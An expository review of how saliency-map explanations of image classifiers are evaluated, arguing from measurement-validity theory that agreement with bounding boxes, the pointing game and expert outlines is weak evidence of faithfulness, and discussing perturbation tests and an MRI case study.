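# Cheap annotations as substitutes for ground truth in tests of interpretability

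## What a faithful explanation is, and what makes a substitute for ground truth valid

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. Many of its methods explain single decisions by producing a picture, a list of words or a short text meant to identify what the model used. These explanations are hard to check because nobody has a list of what the model actually used. Researchers often use labels that people or programs can supply cheaply, such as a rectangle around the object in a photograph, and count an explanation as good if it matches the label. Whether such a match is evidence about the model is a question of measurement, and psychologists worked out much of the relevant theory in the 1950s.

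Most of the work on this problem concerns image classifiers. An image classifier takes in the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as goldfish, cow or car. Developers supply many images with their correct classes, and a training algorithm adjusts millions of numbers inside the classifier until its outputs fit those classes. The usual explanation for one of these outputs is a saliency map, which scores each pixel by its importance to the output. Software then draws the scores as a heat map over the photograph.

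Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe a way to make such a map without looking inside the model. Their program dims random regions of the image with a mask, records the probability of the class in question, and repeats this for N masks. A pixel scores highly if the probability tended to be high when the mask left that pixel visible:

S(λ) ≈ (1 / (E[M] · N)) · Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

Here I is the image, Mᵢ(λ) is how visible mask i leaves pixel λ, f is the classifier's probability for the masked image, and E[M] corrects for how much the masks show on average. In a photograph of sheep that a classifier had partly labelled "cow", the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

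Other methods use the network's internals. Gradient methods compute how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and the popular Grad-CAM combines gradients with the activity of a late layer. The maps from different methods differ, often by a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement comes from different conventions about what a "missing" pixel is, but a user who wants to know what the model relied on still has to choose a map.

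### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most of the vocabulary for judging that choice comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what the model relied on, meaning the parts of the input or of the model's internal state on which the output depended. It is plausible to the degree that it agrees with what a person would point to. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, if developers train a separate program to write explanations in the style of human ones, its texts will sound right but may not describe the model.

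Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because an odd one would at least make the judge suspicious.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, reject the silly ones and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model did.

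From this they conclude that tests of faithfulness should use neither human judgements of an explanation's quality nor human gold labels. A person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Gold labels record what the model should do, but an explanation also has to work for wrong predictions. Read literally, these rules exclude every human-drawn box and outline, but the argument for them shows only that a human label is not the truth about the model. Whether a score against human labels tracks faithfulness well enough to use for a particular model is still an empirical question.

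Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an explanation can be faithful enough without being perfect. Any explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. They therefore ask researchers to grade faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task or a given region of inputs, rather than give a yes-or-no verdict that one counter-example can overturn.

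### Why reliance is costly to establish

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the problem is circular, because anyone who knew which pixels mattered to the model would not need a method to estimate this. But a model is a program, and anyone who has it can run it again with part of the input missing. One could therefore try to find out which parts matter by removing each in turn.

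One obstacle is redundancy. Covering one eye of a cat may not change the classifier's output, because the other eye is enough, but the probability collapses when both are covered. Removing one part at a time therefore misses some of what the classifier relies on, so the experimenter has to try combinations. Even a coarse grid of seven by seven squares allows 2⁴⁹ of them, or about 563 trillion runs for one photograph. The other obstacle is that there is no neutral way to make a part "missing", because something has to fill the hole.

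Perturbation tests are a practical compromise. They remove or restore input regions in the order given by a saliency map and record how the model's output changes. In the deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues, a program ranks the pixels by saliency, replaces the top few per cent with a constant colour, runs the classifier, records the probability of the original class, and continues down the ranking until no original pixel remains. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Suppose the classifier starts at 0.90 for "goldfish" and the program removes a quarter of the pixels at a time. If the probability falls to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0 under one map's ranking, the area is 0.225. If it falls to 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 and 0 under another's, the area is 0.60. A lower score is better, because removing the pixels the model relied on should reduce the probability immediately.

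Insertion runs the other way. It starts from a blurred copy and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a higher area is better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on why such criteria conflict, writes the insertion score as an average:

InsAUC = E[ s(xˢ) ], with S running over the sets of pixels restored so far

Here xˢ is the image with the pixels in S taken from the original and the rest from the blurred copy, and s is the class score. Neither test requires an annotator, and both are still commonly used. For example, *Saliency-R1* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images in words, reports deletion and insertion results as its evidence of faithfulness.

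Their main weakness is that the altered images may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that if the program restores an oval region onto a plain canvas, the classifier may label the image a balloon. To measure this effect, Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with a constant. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, so missing information explains only a small part of the drop.

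A simulation in the same paper shows how this misleads a test. Hooker and colleagues generated data with sixteen features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the uninformative features, so the worst possible ranking looked decent. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and only the informative ones were left.

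Their remedy, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), trains a new model after each round of removal. This takes more computing time, and the retrained model is a different model that may learn cues the original ignored. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that ROAR has a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps.

The choice of replacement for deleted patches affects the results of a deletion test even without retraining. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared several replacements in deletion tests on a classifier of breast MRI scans. With black patches, the best saliency method scored 0.346 and a random ranking scored 0.355. When the team instead blocked the patches inside the network, so that it never processed them, the two best methods scored 0.336 and the random ranking scored 0.512. The order of the methods also changed, but the same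 two led throughout and their confidence intervals overlap, so the change in the gap between the best methods and random is more informative. These results come from one network of moderate accuracy (0.57 on three classes) and 116 test scans.

A perturbation test gives more direct evidence of what a model relies on than any label does, because it queries the model. But the test can still be wrong, and treating its score as ground truth would repeat the mistake it was meant to avoid.

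### From an image label to an expert's outline

A proxy annotation is a cheap label used in place of direct knowledge of what the model relies on. The cheapest is the image label, one word for the whole picture that gives no location. A keypoint is a single annotated pixel that marks a body part, such as the tip of a beak. A bounding box is a rectangle around the whole object, including any background in its corners. A part mask marks all the pixels that belong to one part of the object, such as a wing, so the annotator has to trace the part's edge. An expert outline, such as a radiologist's tracing of a tumour, costs the most because it requires someone with years of training.

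When a label marks a region of an image, a localisation score can measure how well a saliency map overlaps that region. A common score, intersection over union, keeps the map's highest-scoring pixels and divides the number that fall inside the labelled region by the total number of pixels that are in the region, the kept set, or both. The pointing game checks only whether the map's single highest-scoring pixel falls inside the labelled region.

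More detailed or expert annotations describe the object better, but they contain no information about the model. Suppose two classifiers both label a photograph "car", one because of the car and the other because of the road. An annotator's box, a mask of the wheels and an automotive engineer's outline would each be the same for both classifiers, so a faithful map of the one that relies on the road would fail against all three. Petsiuk and colleagues make this point about boxes with the same example and with a classifier that detects cows by the grass; they call localisation "merely a proxy for human explanation".

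Finer labels do help catch maps that match a coarse label by luck. A map that highlights a patch of sky inside a bird's bounding box passes a test against the box but fails one against a mask of the bird. Similarly, a map that highlights the tail when the model relied on the beak passes a test against the bird's outline but fails one against a mask of the beak, though choosing that mask requires already knowing that the beak is the part to check. Finer labels don't help when the model relied on something outside the object.

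The breast MRI study hints that even an expensive outline might distinguish poorly between explanation methods. In malignant cases, most of the class-specific methods (those that explain one chosen class) highlighted the lesion, so they would probably have passed a test against a radiologist's outline. Yet their deletion scores, measured with patches blocked inside the network, ranged from 0.336 to 0.447. Poolpol and colleagues compared the maps with the lesions by eye and did not compute an overlap, so this evidence is only suggestive. Sarpong and Commey state outright that a method can overlap an annotation perfectly and still be unfaithful.

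### What psychologists mean by validity

Psychologists met the same difficulty with anxiety and intelligence, which no one can observe directly. Their older practice was to check a new test against a criterion, such as performance in a factory. If scores on a block-handling test predicted that performance, employers could use the test for hiring without knowing what it measured. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, addressed cases where no available criterion is fully adequate. They called the attribute a test is presumed to measure a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that construct. For the scores at issue here, the construct is faithfulness and the criterion is the box.

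They warned that a criterion may be no more valid than the test it is used to judge. In their example, the standard for a drawing test is a psychiatrist's rating of "compulsive rigidity". The psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. That is not clearly a better sample of rigidity than the way he counts dots on a drawing. Similarly, when a saliency map and a box disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which of them misdescribes the model.

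Cronbach and Meehl replace a single criterion with a nomological network, a set of laws that tie the construct to other constructs and to observations. The network for faithfulness is small, but it yields predictions. Replacing the model's trained weights with random numbers should change a faithful map. Sarpong and Commey note that guided backpropagation, a once popular gradient method, failed this check. Removing the region that a faithful map marks should lower the model's output.

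When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl write, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment. Suppose a map marks a finch's beak, but the probability of "finch" does not change when the experimenter greys the beak out. The map may be wrong. The assumed law, that hiding a feature the classifier uses lowers the probability, may also fail for this bird because the wing carries the same information. Or the grey patch itself may have raised the probability of "finch", offsetting the loss of the beak.

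A poor criterion can be a reasonable starting point. People first trusted thermometers because the mercury roughly agreed with what felt hot. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, physicists found a theory that explained why, and people stopped treating touch as the standard. Object boxes could be a similar starting point for judging saliency maps. But people came to trust thermometers over touch because of other evidence, and a field that only scores saliency maps against boxes never gathers such evidence.

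A rival account, defended by the psychologist Denny Borsboom, requires that the construct exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) finds this too demanding for abilities such as "reasoning" in language models and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach. Reliance looks like an easier case, because an experimenter can change how a program's output depends on its input. Suppose an experimenter retrains a classifier until it relies on the background, keeps the same photographs and boxes, and applies a perfectly faithful method before and after. The method is equally faithful both times but its box score falls sharply, so something other than faithfulness caused the drop.

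Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out a procedure for gathering evidence that a test is valid. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent ways of measuring the same attribute. Discriminant evidence is the lack of strong agreement between measures of different attributes, and they stress that a test can be invalid because it correlates too highly with a measure of something else. In one data set they reanalyse, pupils' ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings apparently reflected a general impression of the classmate, or the habits of the raters, far more than courtesy.

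For a saliency map, convergent evidence would be a box score that rises and falls with a deletion score across methods, and discriminant evidence would be a box score that does not simply reproduce people's opinions of how sensible the maps look. It also helps to include baselines that don't use the model. Hooker and colleagues used a random ranking of pixels and a Sobel filter, which is a fixed formula that picks out edges. They found that the basic gradient methods did no better than random under ROAR. For localisation scores, the equivalent is a centre baseline, which always marks the middle of the image. If it does well, the score depends a good deal on where photographers place their subjects.

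Reliability is the consistency of a measure across items, raters or versions. Campbell and Fiske describe it as agreement between very similar methods, and validity as agreement between very different ones. When two annotators draw nearly the same box around a bird, their agreement is evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show whether the classifier used the bird. The insertion and deletion tests both alter pixels in the order given by a saliency map, so agreement between them is also closer to reliability than to validity.

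The terms for how a score goes wrong come from Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service. In *Validity* (1987), he argued that construct validity is the only type of validity and that it needs several lines of evidence. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two threats to it. Construct under-representation means that a test leaves out part of the attribute. A localisation score that uses only the brightest pixel has this fault, because a map could be right at its peak and wrong everywhere else. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores depend on something outside the attribute. It can make a test too hard, as when slow readers lose marks in a history examination, or too easy, as when a pupil happens to know the passage in a reading test. Irrelevant difficulty lowers the score of a faithful map of the road-reliant car classifier, while irrelevant easiness raises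 the score of a method that finds large central objects whatever the model does.

For Messick, validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. Cronbach and Meehl had made much the same point: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick's 1989 definition, which a *Samuel J. Messick Memorial Lecture* (2011) reproduces, also covers the actions people base on scores. Whether bounding boxes are a valid benchmark therefore depends on the claim being tested. A map's overlap with the boxes can be good evidence that the map finds objects, which is all that someone building an object finder needs, but poor evidence that it shows what the classifier relied on.

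### One hundred photographs

In a hypothetical case, a classifier labels 100 photographs of birds correctly, relying on the bird in 80 of them and on the background, such as the water behind a duck, in the other 20. Two saliency methods explain all 100 outputs. One is perfectly faithful, and the other marks the bird every time, regardless of what the classifier relied on. An evaluator who doesn't know what the classifier relied on scores both methods against boxes drawn around the birds.

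| What the model relied on | Photographs | Faithful method | Method that always marks the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bird | 80 | marks the bird, passes | marks the bird, passes |
| The background | 20 | marks the background, fails (manufactured failure) | marks the bird, passes (hidden failure) |
| Score against boxes | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Explanations that are faithful | 100 | 100 | 80 |

Scoring against the boxes ranks the two methods in the wrong order. A hidden failure is an unfaithful explanation that passes because the proxy annotation cannot reveal its error, and the bird-marking method has 20. A manufactured failure is a faithful explanation that fails because the model relied on something outside the proxy annotation, and the faithful method also has 20. Hidden and manufactured failures are individual instances of what Messick calls irrelevant easiness and irrelevant difficulty,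 respectively.

As long as a map can mark only the bird or the background, simple arithmetic connects the two bottom rows:

box score = faithful explanations + hidden failures − manufactured failures

For the faithful method this is 80 = 100 + 0 − 20, and for the other method it is 100 = 80 + 20 − 0. Hidden failures raise the box score and manufactured failures lower it, so the two can cancel. For example, a third method might mark the bird in 80 randomly chosen photographs and the background in the other 20. On average it has 16 hidden failures and 4 manufactured ones, so only 68 of its explanations are faithful. Its box score is still 80, the same as the faithful method's.

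The bird-marking trick has a counterpart in exams. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) build work tests in which candidates may use an AI assistant, so a candidate can paste in the task and submit whatever the assistant returns. The researchers call the success rate of that strategy the item's AI floor. They advise test-makers to estimate it before using the item, and to try the strongest low-effort strategy as well as the plainest. When explanations are scored against bird boxes, the strongest such strategy is to run an off-the-shelf bird detector and ignore the classifier. This puts the floor at 100, twenty points above the score of a flawless explanation.

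The number of photographs in which the model relied on something outside the box limits how wrong the box score can be. Hidden and manufactured failures together cannot exceed that number, again assuming that a map marks either the bird or the background. If the classifier had relied on the bird in 99 photographs, the box score could have been wrong by at most one point, and the boxes would have been an adequate test of faithfulness for that classifier. Annotators cannot supply this number, however finely they outline the bird, because it is a fact about the model. Finding it requires measuring the model's reliance on at least a sample of the photographs.

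## The pointing game, which scores a map by where its peak falls

The pointing game is the simplest localisation score for a saliency map, because it uses only the map's highest-scoring pixel. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* to compare ways of finding objects in crowded photographs. They mainly wanted maps that locate objects, though they also wanted to explain a classifier's decisions. Other researchers have since used the game to judge explanations, a different use that needs its own evidence.

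### How the game works

A tester starts with a trained classifier and a photograph in which annotators have marked the objects. The tester picks a class that is present, such as "dog", and runs the saliency method to get a map for that class. The map scores a hit if its highest-valued pixel lies on any annotated dog, and a miss otherwise. The accuracy for dogs is the fraction of dog maps that score a hit, and the final score is the mean accuracy over all classes.

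Averaging over classes gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. Suppose 90 of 100 maps for "person" are hits but 3 of 10 maps for "sheep" are. The score is the mean of 90% and 30%, which is 60%, although about 85% of all maps are hits.

The tester takes the class from the annotation, so if the classifier missed a dog, the tester still requests a dog map and scores it. Zhang and colleagues chose this so that the classifier's accuracy would not affect the comparison between maps. It is awkward in a test of explanations, because some maps are for classes the classifier did not detect.

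Zhang and colleagues favoured the pointing game mainly because it needs little post-processing, so it can compare very different kinds of map fairly. It needs no cut-off, whereas a score based on overlap needs one to decide which pixels count as marked. The best cut-off depends on the method, and in their own overlap test it ranged from zero to five times the map's mean value.

But the position of a peak also depends on how the map is processed. Zhang and colleagues blurred the maps of three rival methods, which slightly improved those methods' scores. The method in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) marks each pixel as either in or out, so its maps have no single highest pixel. To get a peak for the pointing game, Fong and colleagues added up masks of four sizes and blurred the sum.

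Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) report a more worrying case in *Ablation Path Saliency*. One version of their method scored 52.4% on 100 photographs, while a baseline that always points at the centre scored 71.4%. They found that smoothing had pushed many peaks to the image's border, so they multiplied each map by a window that suppresses the borders, which raised the score to 76.4%. They had a good reason for the correction, but such a window also moves peaks towards the centre, where photographers tend to put their subjects. The classifier was the same throughout, and we can't tell from the score how much of the 24-point gain came from better explanations.

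### The tolerance and the difficult subset

Zhang and colleagues added a 15-pixel margin around every annotated region to be fair to CAM, a method whose maps were only 7 pixels across in the shorter dimension. Stretching such a map over an image 224 pixels wide makes each cell cover 32 pixels, so the peak can be up to 16 pixels from the feature that produced it. The margin roughly makes up for this.

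The margin also makes the game easier, especially for small objects. In a 224 by 224 image, a 60 by 60 box covers 7.2% of the pixels. Adding 15 pixels on every side raises that to 16.1%, so a randomly chosen pixel is more than twice as likely to score a hit. A 20 by 20 box grows from 0.8% of the image to 5.0%, about six times its original area, while a 150 by 150 box grows from 44.8% to 64.6%, less than one and a half times. With the margin, a map that peaks on the grass just beside a small dog passes. Fong and colleagues later released TorchRay, a software library that includes the game, and its default margin is still 15 pixels, even for methods whose maps are much finer than CAM's.

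Large objects cause a different problem, because almost any map will hit an object that fills the frame. Zhang and colleagues therefore reported a second score for a difficult subset. An image belongs to this subset for a given class if objects of that class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present.

### The original scores

The main test used 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC07, a standard collection with bounding boxes. The table gives the 2016 results for GoogleNet, one of three classifiers in the study. Its last column comes from a separate test of how well a box drawn around the bright part of each map matched the annotated box.

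| Method | Pointing game, all images (%) | Pointing game, difficult subset (%) | Box localisation error (%, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre baseline | 69.5 | 42.6 | not reported |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 57.8 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 41.6 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 41.6 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 48.1 |
| Excitation Backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 38.7 |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 57.0 |

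These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. In tests by Fong and colleagues, Grad-CAM reached 90.4% on the same photographs with a newer classifier. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.7% on photographs from the 2012 edition of the collection.

The centre baseline ignores the classifier and is right 69.5% of the time on VOC07, so a score of 70% there is no evidence that a map contains information about the model. One method, LRP, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, did worse than the baseline, scoring 68.1% with a smaller classifier called CNN-S. On COCO, where images contain more and smaller objects, the centre baseline falls to 27.7%.

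The baseline also scores lower on the difficult subset, which accounts for much of the drop in the other scores. The contrastive method falls from 85.1% on all images to 72.3% on the difficult ones, but it closes 51% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score in the first case and 52% in the second. The plain gradient method closes about a third of the gap in both cases.

None of this shows whether the misses were bad explanations. Zhang and colleagues give two typical failures, a map for "sink" that peaked on the faucet and a map for "skis" that peaked on the ski poles. They say these objects often appear together, so the network's attention "falsely focuses" on the wrong one. But if the classifier had learned to recognise sinks partly by their faucets, the map was correct and was wrongly scored as a failure. They read a similar case the other way, although the only difference was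 that nobody had drawn a box for the label, "father". The map concentrated on the child in the picture, and they took this as a discovery about what the classifier had learned.

Sagemüller and Verdier argue that the misses may be the most informative cases, because they can reveal that a classifier uses the background. They still defend the game as a minimum standard. They take the high scores of existing methods as a sign that classifiers base their decisions largely on the objects, so in their view a useful new method should score about as well.

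This argument is partly right. Nobody gave the classifier any boxes, so a method that beats the centre baseline by twenty points must be getting the object's location from the network. However, a network can represent where an object is without its output depending on that object. For example, of the eight existing methods that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested on brain scans, LayerCAM had the best pointing-game score, at 30.7%, yet its maps were largely insensitive to the classifier's weights. LayerCAM therefore does badly on the same check as guided backpropagation, and some of its hits are probably failures that the pointing game doesn't detect.

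The defence also works better for throwing out bad methods than for ranking good ones. With ResNet-50, Fong and colleagues measured 90.7% for contrastive Excitation Backprop, 90.4% for Grad-CAM, 88.9% for their own method and 86.4% for RISE. If the model relied on the background in just 5% of the images, the test could rank these methods in the wrong order, as it did with the 100 bird photographs. Differences of one to four points are therefore too small to show which method is the most faithful.

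### Why two localisation scores pick opposite winners

The contrastive version of Excitation Backprop has the best pointing-game score in the table but nearly the worst box error. The ordinary version has the lowest box error.

Excitation Backprop starts at the output unit for the chosen class and shares out a total of 1 among the units that feed it, then repeats this layer by layer down towards the image. Each unit receives a share in proportion to its activity times the strength of its connection, and units with negative connections receive nothing:

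P(aⱼ | aᵢ) = Zᵢ · âⱼ · wⱼᵢ if wⱼᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Here aᵢ is the unit passing its share down, aⱼ is a unit below it with activity âⱼ, wⱼᵢ is the weight of the connection between them, and Zᵢ makes the fractions add up to 1. If two units below aᵢ have activities of 3 and 1 and equally strong positive connections to it, they receive 0.75 and 0.25 of its share.

The contrastive version also computes a map for a "not this class" unit, made by reversing the signs of the class unit's connection weights. It subtracts this second map from the first and keeps only the positive values. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the ordinary map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. The subtraction removed what the two maps had in common and left mostly the elephant.

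This is an advantage in the pointing game, where many photographs contain several kinds of object and only the peak counts. But the subtraction often leaves only the most distinctive part of the object. Suppose an elephant fills a 150 by 150 box and the contrastive map marks just the head, a 60 by 60 area inside it. The peak is on the elephant, so the map scores a hit. The overlap between the two boxes is 3,600 divided by 22,500, or 0.16, below the 0.5 that the box test requires. An ordinary map that covers the whole animal passes the box test. Its failure to tell objects apart matters little there, because the test used ImageNet photographs with one dominant object. Zhang and colleagues similarly explain that the box test favours maps that cover the whole object and the pointing game favours maps that distinguish between objects.

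Across the six methods in the table, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.01. The true relationship could be stronger, because six methods are very few and the two tests used different photographs. Still, if both scores measured faithfulness, they should agree to some extent. Campbell and Fiske called such agreement convergent evidence.

Neither score can show which version of Excitation Backprop is more faithful. The ordinary map is meant to show everything that contributed to the "elephant" score, while the contrastive map is meant to show what counted more for "elephant" than against it. An ordinary map that highlights the whole animal and a contrastive map that highlights the trunk could therefore both be right.

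### Scoring the whole map

The pointing game doesn't count saliency away from a map's peak. *CAMERAS* (2021), which introduced a method for making sharper maps, suggests that this is because early maps were too crude for precision to matter.

One fix is to score more pixels. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses a version in which every pixel above a threshold counts as a separate hit or miss. This penalises stray saliency, but it brings back the cut-off that the original game avoided. The energy-based pointing game, which *Score-CAM* (2019) introduced, needs no threshold. It adds up all the saliency inside the box and divides by the total:

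energy-based score = saliency inside the box / saliency in the whole image

A map with 90% of its saliency on the dog scores 0.9 and a map with 20% scores 0.2, even if both peak on the dog's nose.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, use the same ratio but replace the box with a pixel-level mask, and call it relevance mass accuracy. With a mask, relevance on background in the box's corners no longer counts toward the score. Their second score, relevance rank accuracy, takes as many top-ranked pixels as the mask contains and reports the fraction that fall inside it. Because it uses only the ranking of pixels, it is less sensitive to a few extreme values. Neither score requires the map to fill the object, so the map for a classifier that uses only part of a dog can still score high on both, though not on an overlap score.

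Scoring the whole map favors larger objects, which capture more saliency by chance. A map that gives every pixel the same value scores 0.44 if the object fills 44% of the image and 0.02 if it fills 2%. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the energy-based score by the object's share of the image. They call the result lift, and a uniform map has a lift of 1. In their tests, Grad-CAM did about equally well relative to chance on ordinary photographs and brain scans, with a median lift of 1.53 on the photographs and 1.65 on the scans, even though its median energy-based score was 71.2% on the photographs and only 3.4% on the scans.

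In Messick's terms, these variants reduce construct under-representation, since they use the whole map rather than one pixel. They still do not account for a classifier's reliance on evidence outside the object, and they can penalise a faithful map more than the original game does. If a classifier recognises huskies mostly by the snow, a faithful map gets a low energy-based score, but the original game might have counted it as a hit if its highest pixel was on the dog. Arras and colleagues raise the problem of background reliance for all localisation scores on real photographs, and they addressed it by building synthetic images in which the background carries no information.

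### Whether a good score helps people

Explanations are supposed to be useful, so another test could be whether maps with good localisation scores help people more. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 lay participants. Each saw a photograph, the classifier's top label and its confidence, and had to decide whether the label was correct. Some also saw a saliency map, either from Grad-CAM or from the method of Fong and colleagues.

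The researchers then took 150 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet and 150 from a collection of dog breeds. They scored each map on the pointing game, with the 15-pixel margin, and on two measures of overlap with a box. They correlated these scores with how often participants judged the label correctly. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21 for the pointing game, 0.22 for overlap, and 0.15 for pass-or-fail overlap. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. For every other combination of method and collection, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

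The study's design may explain some of this weakness. A pointing-game result for one image is either a hit or a miss, and the study guaranteed only two participants for each pairing of image and explanation, so both measures were noisy. The researchers also had to exclude photographs that the classifier got wrong, because the boxes mark the true class and the maps explain the predicted one. The right answer for every remaining photograph was to accept the classifier's label, so the correlations don't show whether a well-placed map helps people notice mistakes, which is one of the main reasons for showing it to them.

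As a control, one group in the same study saw heat maps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier, much like the method that always marks the bird. On ImageNet, including images altered to fool the classifier, this group was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Grad-CAM and 72.4% for people who saw only the confidence score. The differences between the three kinds of heat map were not statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heat maps often highlight the main object whether or not the classifier is right. Such a map scores well in the pointing game but gives the user little help in judging whether the classifier is right.

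These results are about whether maps help people, and even a faithful map might not help someone who can't tell two breeds of terrier apart. The study is good evidence against using the pointing-game score to choose a map for users, but only indirect evidence about whether the score reflects what the model relies on.

### Brain tumours outlined by radiologists

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) compares the pointing game with perturbation tests on the same maps. It uses 3,064 brain MRI images from 233 patients, each showing a meningioma, a glioma or a pituitary tumour. Experienced radiologists outlined every tumour, so the outlines are about as good as proxy annotations get.

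The researchers trained two versions of a ResNet-50 classifier. The baseline learned only to name the tumour. The other also learned to produce consistent Grad-CAM maps, through a technique called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC). If someone flips a scan left to right, its map should flip too. CGC applies a random crop and flip to each scan and adds a penalty to the training objective:

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

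Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the transformed map of scan i and the map of the transformed scan j, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. The penalty is small when a scan's two maps resemble each other more than they resemble the maps of other scans. Training did not use the radiologists' outlines.

Akter and colleagues split the patients into five groups and tested each group with models trained on the other four. They used three perturbation tests: insertion, deletion and IROF (Iterative Removal of Features). IROF divides the scan into patches, 70 in this study, and removes them in order of average saliency. A higher IROF score is better because it means the model's predicted probability fell faster as patches were removed.

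| Measure | Baseline | CGC | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy (%) | 93.63 | 94.87 | higher |
| Pointing game (%) | 27.24 | 36.02 | higher |
| Relevance mass accuracy (%) | 11.17 | 18.01 | higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| IROF | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

Both localisation scores rose substantially. Insertion improved, deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better agreement with the outlines should not count as better faithfulness, and the table supports that. The table does not show that faithfulness stayed the same, because the changes in insertion and deletion, both 0.05, are smaller than the standard deviations of the scores across the five groups, which were 0.06 to 0.07.

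The scores also suggest that the perturbation tests were measuring something other than the quality of the maps. For the baseline model, meningiomas had an excellent insertion score of 0.96 but a poor deletion score of 0.69. Pituitary tumours showed the reverse, with 0.43 on insertion and 0.07 on deletion. One simple explanation is that the classifier tends to call a damaged scan a meningioma. The probability of "meningioma" would then stay high whatever the experimenter removed, while the probability of "pituitary tumour" would fall sharply. Scoring a random ranking of pixels would have tested this, but the study compares only the two trained models. The size of the removed pieces may also matter, since deletion works pixel by pixel and IROF works by patches. Poolpol and colleagues list this size among the choices that affect such tests.

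CGC changes the classifier as well as its maps. The extra training may have led the classifier to rely more on the tumour, and the Grad-CAM maps may correctly show this. In that case the pointing game score would rise and faithfulness would stay level, because the maps before and after training would be equally faithful to their respective classifiers. Alternatively, the maps may have moved onto the tumour while the classifier kept using whatever it used before, which would produce the same localisation scores.

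The pituitary tumours show that a low score can have more than one explanation. The baseline model classified 94.9% of them correctly, but its maps peaked inside the tumour only 7.1% of the time. The maps may have been unfaithful, or they may have been too coarse. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, working with another set of brain scans, estimate that a target must cover about four cells of a map before the peak can reliably land inside it. Pituitary tumours in their scans filled 1.4% of the image on average. A ResNet-50 produces a 12 by 12 grid from scans of the size Akter and colleagues used, and a tumour filling 1.4% of that grid would cover about two cells.

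The classifier may also have been using something other than the tumour. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, studied the same scans that Akter and colleagues later used, and identified the tumour type with high accuracy using no information about the tumour itself. They suggest that the cue comes from how radiologists chose which slice of each brain to include. Different slices show different anatomy, so if the choice depends on the type of tumour, a classifier can infer the type from the anatomy. A faithful map for a classifier that learned this cue would mark healthy tissue, and the pointing game would wrongly count it as a failure.

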